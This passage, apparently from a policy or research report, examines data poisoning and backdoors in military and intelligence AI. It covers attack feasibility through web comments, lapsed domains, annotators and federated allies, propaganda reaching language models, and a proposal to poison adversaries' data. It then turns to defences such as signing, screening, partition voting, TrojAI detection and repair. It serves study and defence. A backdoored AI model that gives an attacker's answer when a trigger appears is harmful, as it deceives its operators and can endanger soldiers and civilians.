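The results of Hu and colleagues do not fit neatly with the idea that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned documents whatever the model's size. With 50,000 such documents and the rare trigger, the attack worked on 0.6% of requests to a model with 600 million parameters, 20.8% with 1.7 billion and 0.8% with 4 billion. Each figure comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference. When poisoned documents were a fixed 0.1% of the training data, larger models were clearly more vulnerable. Together, the two studies suggest that an attacker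 needs far more examples for a complicated backdoor that must survive later training, but that a tiny percentage of bad data does not by itself show that a model is safe.

The share of poisoned text remains the natural measure of damage to a model's overall quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), for instance, examines how that quality falls as the share rises.

### Public web pages

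To poison a model through the open web, an attacker has to get text onto a page that a developer's software will copy, and the text then has to survive the developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments that strangers post under articles. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed filters for language and quality:

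0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About one attempt in 750 would therefore succeed. To get 250 documents into the training data, an attacker would have to try nearly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. They posted nothing on real websites, and some sites with comments block automated posting, so the true success rate may be lower. Planted advertisements did not work, because their content did not appear in the text the software extracted.

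Later training can remove much of the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training data, it raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points. After the model was trained to follow instructions using clean data, only 2.6 points remained. The smallest model kept more of the bias, at 7.4 of 18.6 points.

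Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that their larger agents kept the backdoor better. One possible reason is that clean training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general bias, but hardly any examples of what to do when a trigger appears.

Poisoned comments are a threat to the language model that summarises reports for an intelligence officer, but not directly to a drone's vehicle detector, because it learns from images.

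### Open datasets and model libraries

Large image datasets are often lists of web addresses with captions, because the images would be expensive to store and may be under copyright. Each user downloads the images from those addresses. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found that some of the addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed. Anyone could buy such a domain and supply different images to everyone who downloaded the dataset afterwards.

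Carlini and colleagues could have replaced 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used collections, for $60. That is 40,000 images in a collection of 400 million. For each of the ten datasets they studied, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images. Older datasets were more vulnerable because more of their websites had lapsed. However, an attacker could not change the captions, which rules out some kinds of poisoning.

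Those prices are now out of date. Carlini and colleagues warned the datasets' maintainers, and six of the ten added a check that compares each downloaded file with a digital fingerprint of the original. The check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as resized pictures. An army can avoid later substitutions by keeping its own copy of a dataset, but any bad images already in the copy will remain.

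Carlini and colleagues also described a weakness in the copies of Wikipedia that developers train on. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but a copy made before they do preserves it. Because the copying followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could time an edit to be included. The remedies are to copy pages in a random order or to wait for corrections before publishing the copy.

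A model library is a website where developers share finished models. Someone who uploads a poisoned model has controlled all its training, so the number of bad examples hardly matters. The hard part is persuading an army or its contractor to choose that model over better-known ones. Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which researchers deliberately trained backdoors into models, and the backdoors survived later safety training. An army therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning a public model on trustworthy footage will remove a backdoor.

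### A test on military vehicles

Most of these experiments involved language models, but Liezenga and colleagues, the Dutch team that collected its own vehicle pictures, tested an attack on a military detector. Their dataset had 1,456 images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars. They added a small coloured patch to some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck", then measured how often the patch made the trained detector report a truck.

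| Share of training images poisoned | Highest success rate | Accuracy score on clean images in the same test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94 to 95 |
| 20% | 10% | 88 |
| 30% | 39% | 80 |
| 40% | 52% | 72 |

The accuracy score, out of 100, reflects both missed objects and false reports. The attack worked about half the time only after it had damaged the detector so badly that its makers would probably have noticed. The poisoned detectors often mistook vehicles for trucks even without the patch. Liezenga and colleagues concluded that the errors seemed to come more from the wrong labels than from the patch, so the attack behaved more like crude mislabelling than a true backdoor.

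Thirty percent of the Ukrainian archive is 1.5 million frames, far too many for one saboteur to change unnoticed, but 30% of the Dutch dataset was at most about 440 images. The experiment used a single small dataset, so it cannot show whether someone attacking a large archive would need to alter the same share or only a few hundred images.

The result offers little comfort for other reasons too. The attack's inventors had more success on ordinary photographs, reaching 48.5% and 75.7% on two standard collections with 30% poisoning. Liezenga and colleagues also warn that stealthier attacks need much less data against models that only classify pictures, and that somebody might adapt these attacks to detectors. On the other hand, they added the patch digitally and did not test whether a real patch on a muddy tank, filmed from a moving drone, would trigger the same behaviour.

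### Annotators and staged scenes

An annotator controls the labels but usually not the pictures. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, though researchers have studied this risk less than the risk from web data. A volunteer who labelled only 1% of the Ukrainian archive would have handled 50,000 frames, so mislabelling a few hundred would not be difficult.

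The annotator would still need a trigger that already appeared in the footage and that the enemy could reproduce later. Other annotators might also have labelled similar vehicles correctly, which would weaken the link between the trigger and the false label. If two people label each frame independently, a lone saboteur's false labels will produce disagreements that a supervisor can investigate.

An enemy army has the opposite problem, because it controls what a drone films but not how the footage is labeled. If it paints a strange mark on a tank and the annotator still labels the vehicle correctly, the model learns nothing false. A staged scene therefore has to fool the annotator, as a good inflatable tank might.

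A single decoy could supply hundreds of frames within seconds. But the 250 documents in the language model experiment all contained different text, so hundreds of near-copies of one scene might have less effect on a model. The enemy also does not know which footage the other side will keep, label and train on. Building decoys may still be worthwhile, because they can draw fire from expensive weapons even if no model is trained on footage of them.

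### Bad data from an ally

When allies put their images in a shared archive, other members can inspect what each country adds. Federated learning removes this check because the images stay in each country. In the earlier example, Estonia had 100,000 of the 400,000 images, so its updates count for a quarter. Suppose an intruder adds a few hundred images of marked tanks, labeled as trucks, to Estonia's data. Estonia's engineers train on them in good faith, and their update carries the backdoor. Averaging reduces its effect to a quarter. But Germany and Poland have no images of marked tanks, so their updates do little to counter the backdoor, while Estonia's reinforce it in every round. Over hundreds of rounds, it can become part of the shared model.

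An intruder who also controlled Estonia's training software could exaggerate the country's update or overstate the number of images used to produce it. The coordinator can limit the size of each update and the weight given to each country, but this also limits how much an honest member with a large archive can contribute.

*DOPA* (2025) describes a backdoor attack by a single participant. For the attack to succeed, the model must give the attacker's answer when the trigger is present and still perform well on its normal task. Allies could therefore all test the shared model on their own footage and find nothing wrong. Several participants can also work together, for instance by dividing the trigger among them. *SoK* (2026) reviews attacks of this kind.

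An allied government would have little reason to poison its partners' model, since it would lose their trust if they found out. The greater danger is an enemy who has broken into one member's network or recruited one of its contractors. Leaving out the least protected member would reduce this danger, but its images may cover places that nobody else has filmed.

Partners on Ukraine's training platform have no direct access to the frames, so a careless British company should not be able to corrupt a model that Denmark trains. The danger is that a false label added to the archive in Kyiv could reach every partner that trains on that data.

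### The Pravda network

The clearest real attempt to influence AI through public data comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unrelated to the Soviet newspaper. A French government agency exposed it in February 2024. It had more than 190 websites and published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a European language model. The sites have few human readers. The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, and Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that the network aimed to influence chatbots rather than people.

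In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published an audit that tested ten leading chatbots using 15 false stories. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time.

An audit of answers alone cannot show whether a chatbot's false claims came from its training data or from a web search, though many people took this one as evidence that Russia had poisoned the models' training. A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false article it has just retrieved, even if nothing like it was in the training data, and Sadeghi and Blachez themselves wrote of "retrieved data". If retrieval is the cause, the remedy is fairly simple, because the operator can block the website.

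*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit from April 2025, offers another explanation. Researchers in Britain and Switzerland asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each one to allow for random variation. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. The researchers attributed the citations to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. They also criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing the full set, and failing to separate answers that repeated a claim from those that called it disinformation.

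The pattern of citations supports them. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were to the ten narrow questions. None of the 96 answers to the three broad questions cited it, though about ten would have at the narrow questions' rate. The sample is small, however, and the chatbots have since changed.

A propagandist can also exploit a data void, because it is much easier to dominate a subject on which nobody else has written than to outweigh thousands of reliable articles. Intelligence officers often ask about such subjects, for example a minor Russian brigade or a village near the front. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, cites an experiment in which attacks on retrieval succeeded more than 90% of the time with only five planted documents per question. An army can defend itself by choosing which documents its system may retrieve, but it will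 then miss useful reports from the open web.

### What reaches the training data

There is now some evidence that Pravda articles could also enter training data. DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the Common Crawl web archive contained about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This is still a tiny amount, since each monthly release of the archive covers roughly 2 billion pages. DFRLab could not test whether any model had learned from the pages, because the training data for the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, ended in December 2023.

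DFRLab therefore tested older material. The model reproduced a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word when given its opening. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Being in the archive is evidently not enough for a model to reproduce a text, and developers' filters may explain some of the difference.

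DFRLab also writes that once such material is in a model, the only remedy is to retrain it from scratch. That claim goes further than the evidence it cites, Souly and colleagues' study that needed 250 documents. They planted backdoors, not propaganda, and in one experiment further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. Developers can also filter their data before training, as the makers of TildeOpen did when they removed Pravda sites. But DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, which few developers would exclude, so blocking websites does not catch everything.

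*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, a study in *Nature* by Waight, Yang and colleagues, gives stronger evidence that a state can influence models through their training. The researchers searched a large open collection of training text for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Such material made up 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and as much as 24% of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. The researchers then trained an open model, Llama 2, further on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

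This happened without anyone having to break into a system or hide a trigger. State media make up a large part of the Chinese-language web because the government controls the press, and the government need not have been targeting foreign AI. For an analyst, the result may be much the same as deliberate poisoning. A model that draws on Chinese-language text to assess China's leaders could be too favourable to them, and asking the same question in English might reveal the difference.

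### Military cases and the argument for attacking first

No poisoning of a fielded military system appears to have been publicly confirmed. Liezenga and colleagues do not report one, and the main published argument for using poisoning as a weapon does not include one. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a successful backdoor is hard to notice, a victim would have good reason to keep it secret, and investigators may mistake sabotage for bad labelling. Without confirmed cases, claims about how often armies face such attacks are guesses.

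In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the data behind Chinese and Russian military AI. One aim would be to make their drones misidentify American vehicles. American law allows covert action abroad if the president approves it and Congress receives notice, and Conti argues that poisoning fits these rules, even in peacetime. Recruiting an engineer on the other side would be the surest method, but also the most difficult and dangerous.

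Conti argues that poisoning is cheap for the attacker and expensive to defend against. It could also work without corrupting every model, because commanders who suspect poisoning may go back to slower human judgement. The main risk for an attacker is retaliation, and the United States is especially exposed because its own military AI relies on open, commercial and foreign data. Conti acknowledges this and concludes that the country should prepare both to attack and to defend itself.

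The danger to civilians is a more serious objection. A detector that no longer recognises tanks may start to mistake other vehicles for them, and the enemy may keep using the faulty weapon. Conti wants planners to follow the principles of the law of war even where they are not legally binding. Planners would attack only military systems and choose triggers that appear only in clearly military situations. That would rule out poisoning a public dataset, because hospitals, car makers and allies may train on the same files.

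Even an attacker inside an enemy laboratory could not be confident of the result. Hu and colleagues repeated the same attack three times on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and it worked on between 24% and 84% of requests. They could measure this because they had the finished models. A government that had poisoned a rival's data usually could not test the rival's model, and the rival might retrain it at any time.

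## Can poisoned data and models be found and repaired?

A defender, unlike most attackers, can test the finished model, but does not know whether anyone has tampered with it or which trigger to try. An army can check its data before training, limit the harm that bad examples do during training, inspect and repair the finished model, and keep other methods ready in case the model fails. Each defence depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to break.

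### Signing data and recording their history

Engineers can detect later tampering with a frame of drone video by storing a hash, a short code calculated from the frame and its label. If someone changes the label or even a single pixel, the code no longer matches. An intruder might replace the hash too, so the owner signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 5 million frames would take up only 160 megabytes.

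The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with two other American agencies and the cyber security agencies of Britain, Australia and New Zealand. Its intended readers include defence companies and owners of national security systems, according to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The agencies recommend digitally signing the original data and having anyone who changes them sign the new version. A log that people can add to but not rewrite should record every change. Engineers should check the database's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, stop and audit the whole database.

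This would prevent an intruder from quietly relabelling tanks in an archive, but it would not help with a label that was already false when the annotator signed it. If a drone films an inflatable tank and the annotator takes it for a real one, the camera's and annotator's signatures are both valid but the label is wrong. Provenance proves who supplied a file and whether it has changed since, but not that its contents are true. The NSA and its partners acknowledge this limit for content credentials, which are signed records of a picture's origin and edits.

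Sharing data makes signatures harder to use. Ukraine removes identifying details from frames before partners train on them, and any edit to a file breaks the camera's signature. The ministry can sign the edited frame, but the partner then has to trust the ministry instead of checking the camera's signature. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for the Israeli think tank INSS, Hershkovitz (2026) adds that tracking a large, busy data pipeline produces a huge volume of records, and that permanent logs can conflict with privacy laws that require deletion.

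An army that buys a finished model often can't check the data it was trained on. The agencies suggest asking the supplier to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, but a supplier that has never looked for any could truthfully certify this. They also suggest asking for evidence that the supplier's filters work, which is more useful, although they admit that filtering web data is "a best-effort endeavor".

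### Screening for altered images

Software can search the data for examples that look out of place. Hershkovitz thinks this is fast, takes few resources and works well against crude attacks such as mass relabelling. However, a careful attacker makes the bad examples look ordinary, and a strict filter also throws away rare but genuine examples.

For data from the web, NSA and its partners suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This test can fail when one group runs many websites, and the Pravda network had more than 190. The test is also useless for footage that only one drone has recorded.

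Liezenga and colleagues, who had tested coloured patches as triggers on a vehicle detector, also built AutoDetect, a tool to find such patches. It uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. They trained it on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well. It rebuilds patches with unusual colours and sharp contrasts badly, so the difference between the original and the rebuilt image, called the reconstruction error, is large.

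A typical patch in the experiment was 25 pixels square in an image 320 pixels square, or about 0.6% of the picture, so it would hardly affect the average error of the whole image. AutoDetect therefore slides a 25-pixel window across the image, calculates the average error at each position and takes the highest value as the image's score. It flags the image if this score is unusually high compared with the window errors in images known to be clean.

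The researchers measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Method | COCO photographs | VOC2007 photographs | Military and civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.725 | 0.902 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.555 | 0.538 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | 0.939 | not tested |

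PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where it is used to find defects in nearly identical products. Three other factory inspection methods did no better than guessing on COCO, probably because everyday scenes vary too much. TRACE examines how a trained detector responds to an image, and its figures come from its own developers. PAD was designed to locate patches and needs no clean images for comparison, which could suit an army without clean images it trusts. But it was so slow that the team ran it on only a tenth of the COCO test images. AutoDetect needed 99 clean images for the military dataset, few enough for a person to check by hand.

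AutoDetect is much worse at finding small patches. With the same window, its score on COCO was 0.527 for patches 15 pixels wide and 0.503 for 10 pixels, which is practically guessing. A 10-pixel window raised the score for 10-pixel patches only to 0.632. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model well enough to matter, but it is too early to dismiss them. When the team poisoned 30% of the training images for the newer of its two detectors, the 10-pixel patch worked best of the nine sizes tried. The results varied erratically with size, so this may be chance.

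AutoDetect also cannot find a false label on an unaltered picture, and nobody has tested it on patches physically attached to a vehicle.

Half the images in these tests contained a patch, while an attacker might poison only 250 frames in an archive of 5 million. Suppose a tool catches 95% of poisoned frames and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It would flag about 238 poisoned frames and 250,000 clean ones. At 30 seconds a frame, one person would need about a year to check the flagged frames, compared with about 20 years for the whole archive. Deleting every flagged frame would be faster, but the army might lose its first pictures of a new kind of tank cage because they looked strange.

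### Training many models and letting them vote

Some poisoned examples will probably get past the filters, so engineers can also limit how much each one affects the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this by splitting the training data into parts, training a separate model on each part and combining the models' predictions by vote. Each example's contents alone determine which part it joins, so adding a bad example does not move the others.

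Suppose engineers split 5 million frames into 1,000 parts of 5,000. Shown a new picture, 700 models answer "tank" and 300 answer "truck". A poisoned frame enters only one part, so it can change only one vote. Each vote that switches from "tank" to "truck" narrows the gap by two. If n₁ models choose the winning answer and n₂ choose the runner-up, the result survives at least

r = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − 1) / 2⌋

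poisoned examples, where the brackets mean rounding down. Here r is 199, because 199 switched votes leave "tank" ahead by 501 to 499. One more could produce a tie, which the formula counts as a defeat.

The guarantee holds no matter how the attacker designs the frames. Altering a frame already in the archive counts as two changes, because it removes one frame and adds another that may join a different part. The 700 to 300 result therefore survives 199 added frames but only 99 altered ones. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting also protects against backdoors, as long as the trigger does not fool models trained on clean data.

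*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that majority voting assumes poisoned examples are few compared with the whole dataset. A larger archive therefore gives more protection, even against an attacker who needs only a fixed number of examples. With 50 million frames, engineers could train 10,000 models on parts of the same size, and a vote with the same 70 to 30 split would withstand at least 1,999 poisoned frames. Adding clean data to a single model's training set is less reliable, because ordinary frames do little to correct a backdoor if none of them shows the trigger. The NSA and its partners nevertheless recommend it as a way to "outnumber" poisoned examples.

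The guarantee is weaker for video than it looks, because the 300 frames of a ten-second clip could be spread across almost 300 parts and change more than 199 votes. As with differential privacy, engineers can treat a whole flight as one record, so that the guarantee applies to a number of poisoned flights rather than frames.

Allies can apply the same idea to whole countries. Suppose nine allies each train a model on their own data, and the models vote 7 to 2 for "tank". The formula gives r = 2, so two corrupt allies could reduce the result to 5 to 4 but not reverse it, however many frames they poisoned. This assumes that the allies' data and models are separate. If all nine start from the same backdoored public model, one attack could change every vote.

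Each model is less accurate because it trains on less data. On the illustrative curve used earlier, a detector that misses 30 out of 100 vehicles would miss about 47 if it trained on a ninth of the data. Voting can recover some of the lost accuracy, but not for a vehicle that only one ally has filmed. Eight models that have never seen the British radar vehicle could outvote the one that recognises it.

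Levine and Feizi used standard image collections to measure how much accuracy is lost when the training data is split. The loss was small for handwritten digits. With 1,200 parts, the vote was 96% accurate, and at least half the test images were guaranteed to keep their correct answer after up to 448 training images were added or removed. The loss was larger for photographs of animals and vehicles. With 50 parts, accuracy was 70% and the same guarantee covered only nine changes. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 56% and the guarantee to five changes, because the individual models had become so inaccurate that they often disagreed.

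The results were much better when the researchers assumed that an attacker could change labels but not images. Every model could then learn general visual features from the full set of images, and the researchers had to divide only the labels among the models. With the labels split into 1,000 parts, the vote on the same photographs was 89% accurate, and the guarantee covered 392 false labels. An army that signs images at the camera but worries about its annotators is in a similar position, although signing would not protect it from staged scenes.

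A better method might reduce the loss of accuracy, but perhaps not by much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any defence can withstand. If the conjecture is right, voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when the models learn efficiently from little data. But a cheap drone chip could not run 1,000 models. It would be more practical to run the vote on a server and look for labels in the archive that differ from what most of the models predict.

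In federated learning, the coordinator can limit a bad contributor's influence by replacing the average of the parties' updates with their median. If eight allies propose changing a parameter by 0.1 and the ninth proposes 50, the average is 5.6 but the median is still 0.1. The median protects against extreme values but not against an attacker who stays within the normal range. It can also exclude the updates of an honest ally with unusual data, such as Finland's images of snow.

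### The TrojAI tests

Training can be sabotaged even when the data are good. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) mentions an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme on finding backdoors in finished models. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started the programme in 2020.

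The programme's testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, detected objects or malicious software, processed text, or controlled simulated robots. The largest were language models with 9 billion parameters. Research teams practised on published models, then submitted detection software to NIST, which ran it on machines without a network connection. The software had to work without the teams' help on models they could not examine. In later rounds, the teams sometimes had only one clean and one poisoned model to practise on.

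The two best methods were weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when engineers have similar ones for comparison. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the drone detector, software would search for a small mark that makes the model report trucks when added to pictures of many different tanks. A clean model should need a large change to the picture before it mistakes a tank for a truck, so a small mark that works on many tanks is suspicious. Trigger inversion takes much more computing than weight analysis, and it assumes that the trigger is small and always looks the same.

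The scores are on the same scale as AutoDetect's, but compare poisoned models with clean ones. In the two rounds on object detection, the task closest to a drone's, the best trigger inversion scores were 0.96 and 0.93. In one round on network traffic, the score was only 0.71.

Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 in a round on language models, but the hidden test contained only 12 models and every trigger was a fixed string of words. The testers later tried those four detectors on models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst did little better than chance. In an earlier round on question answering, however, less reliable backdoors barely affected the results. An enemy might accept a backdoor that hides only one tank in three, so armies need detectors that can find unreliable backdoors too.

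The detectors also did poorly on unfamiliar models. One team's software did well in the third image round but badly on models from the rounds before and after it. Combining detectors from different teams helped on the test models, but less consistently on a further set that the testers had held back. Hershkovitz is more pessimistic, writing that many detectors barely beat chance when an attacker has poisoned less than 1% of the data. TrojAI's high scores show that detectors can find the kinds of backdoor the testers planted, but they are weaker evidence that detectors would find one an intelligence service had designed to escape these tests.

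Some of the models that set off alarms had not been poisoned. A model whose training images always show cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow, and an enemy could exploit that shortcut much as it would a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans". An army would want to fix both kinds of weakness, but it would have reason to look for a saboteur only if the trigger had been planted.

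A reconstructed trigger would be more useful if soldiers could recognise it on a vehicle. One team used an image generator to make its reconstructions clearer, then asked 100 people to identify each trigger from eight options. Of these, 92% recognised a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognised a wood-grain texture, fewer than expected by chance.

Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible triggers is enormous, and a trigger can be an idea instead of an exact phrase. They recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. They also want provenance checks, filters and monitoring during use, because no single safeguard is enough. A joint certification body could help small NATO members that cannot afford their own. But each round of retraining changes the model,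 so an army that updates its detectors every few weeks would need the body to retest them just as often.

### Repairing a poisoned model

If an inspection finds a backdoor, the most reliable remedy, according to Hershkovitz, is to retrain the model fully on verified clean data. This is affordable for a small model that detects vehicles but could cost well over $100 million for a large foundation model. Engineers also have to know which data are clean, and provenance records can help them find out.

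This repair requires less retraining when the data is split among models that vote. With 1,000 models, 50 poisoned frames can affect at most 50 of them, so engineers need to retrain only those. If the bad data came from one of nine allies, the others can drop that ally's model while it is replaced.

Other repairs change the existing model. Pruning removes the parts that seem to respond to the trigger, but may also remove parts the model needs for its normal work. Selective amnesia, a method developed by a TrojAI team, first trains the model on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. Engineers then retrain it on the task with a small set of correctly labeled images. They can do this without knowing the trigger, but they need some data they can trust.

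TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁) / A₀ × C₁ / C₀

A₀ and A₁ are the attack's success rates before and after the repair, and C₀ and C₁ are the model's accuracy on clean data before and after. Suppose a repair cuts the attack's success from 90% to 9% but reduces accuracy from 95% to 76%. It removes 90% of the attack's success and keeps 80% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A commander would want to see both factors, because a repaired detector that misses many more ordinary tanks could be worse than one with a backdoor the enemy rarely uses.

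In a test on image models, the backdoor attack still worked 24% of the time after simple pruning, and accuracy on clean images fell to 71%. Pruning also cut the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor to 51%, so an army should not prune every model as a precaution. A better method used a second model to correct the image model's internal signals as it processed each image. This reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and kept accuracy at 96%. But the second model had learned from 288 similar image models, half of them with backdoors, and an army would rarely have such a collection. When the method's 300 reference images came from a different kind of data, the attack succeeded 29% of the time.

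Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming the model is still unsolved. After a repair, engineers can show that the known trigger no longer works, but they cannot be sure that the attacker planted no others.

### Using a model that may be poisoned

Hershkovitz therefore advises those in charge of military and intelligence systems to assume that some poisoning will happen and to plan to work under uncertainty. They should know where their data came from, how much to trust them and what to do when they can no longer be trusted. Hershkovitz also warns that the mere suspicion of poisoning can slow operations or lead commanders to abandon their AI, which would give the enemy the initiative.

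How well this advice works in targeting depends on the kind of mistake. If a poisoned detector reports a bus as a tank, an operator who looks at the video can stop the attack. If it reports a tank as a truck or misses it, there may be no alert for the operator to check. Requiring human approval for each strike therefore protects civilians better than it protects the army from tanks the detector fails to identify.

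To find missed tanks, analysts have to watch some video that the detector did not flag. Suppose a backdoor hides 50 tanks a month, each in a different one of 100,000 video streams. If analysts review a random 2% of the streams each month without the detector's help, they have about a 64% chance of including at least one of the tanks in the first month (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and 87% over two months. Reviewing 2,000 streams a month is a lot of work but possible for a large army. The check would not find a backdoor that the enemy was saving for a major offensive.

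Commanders also need to decide in advance what should make them stop trusting a model. On a battlefield, the speed of a decline in performance could mislead them about its cause. NSA and its partners suggest that a gradual decline probably means the world has changed, while a sudden one probably means an attack. But a new type of drone can cause a sudden failure without any poisoning, and Hershkovitz notes that attackers can make damage build up slowly so that it looks natural. A backdoor may not affect average performance at all.

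A more useful warning sign is a rise in disagreement between the model and an independent source, such as a radar or a detector trained on different data. If the two normally disagree about 5% of vehicles and the rate rises to 15%, the army can restrict the suspect model before it knows the cause. Hershkovitz goes too far in arguing that errors in satellite systems are especially hard to notice because there are no redundant sensors or human observers to check them. The Space Force already buys observations from commercial telescopes, though a small army may have only one source.

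If AI saves analysts 90% of their search time, switching the detector off completely would mean they need ten times as many hours to search the same video. The enemy could then benefit from a false rumour of poisoning. A better response is to keep using the detector to suggest where analysts should look, but require a second source before a strike. The army could also go back to a version of the model from before the suspect data arrived. At the rate of decline in the earlier example, a version one month older would miss fewer than two extra vehicles per 100. This would not help if the older version had the same backdoor.

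These precautions need time and a working connection. An analyst can take a minute to check a parked howitzer, but nobody can check the target of a drone that has lost contact on its final approach. The operator has to take precautions before launch, for example by choosing the target personally and using software that only follows it, or by limiting the drone to an area with no civilians. Operators could reasonably keep using a doubtful model in an interceptor that hunts Shaheds over empty fields, because a mistake there is less likely to kill a civilian, and a Shahed that gets through might kill one. They should not use an equally doubtful model in a drone that selects vehicles on its own in a town.
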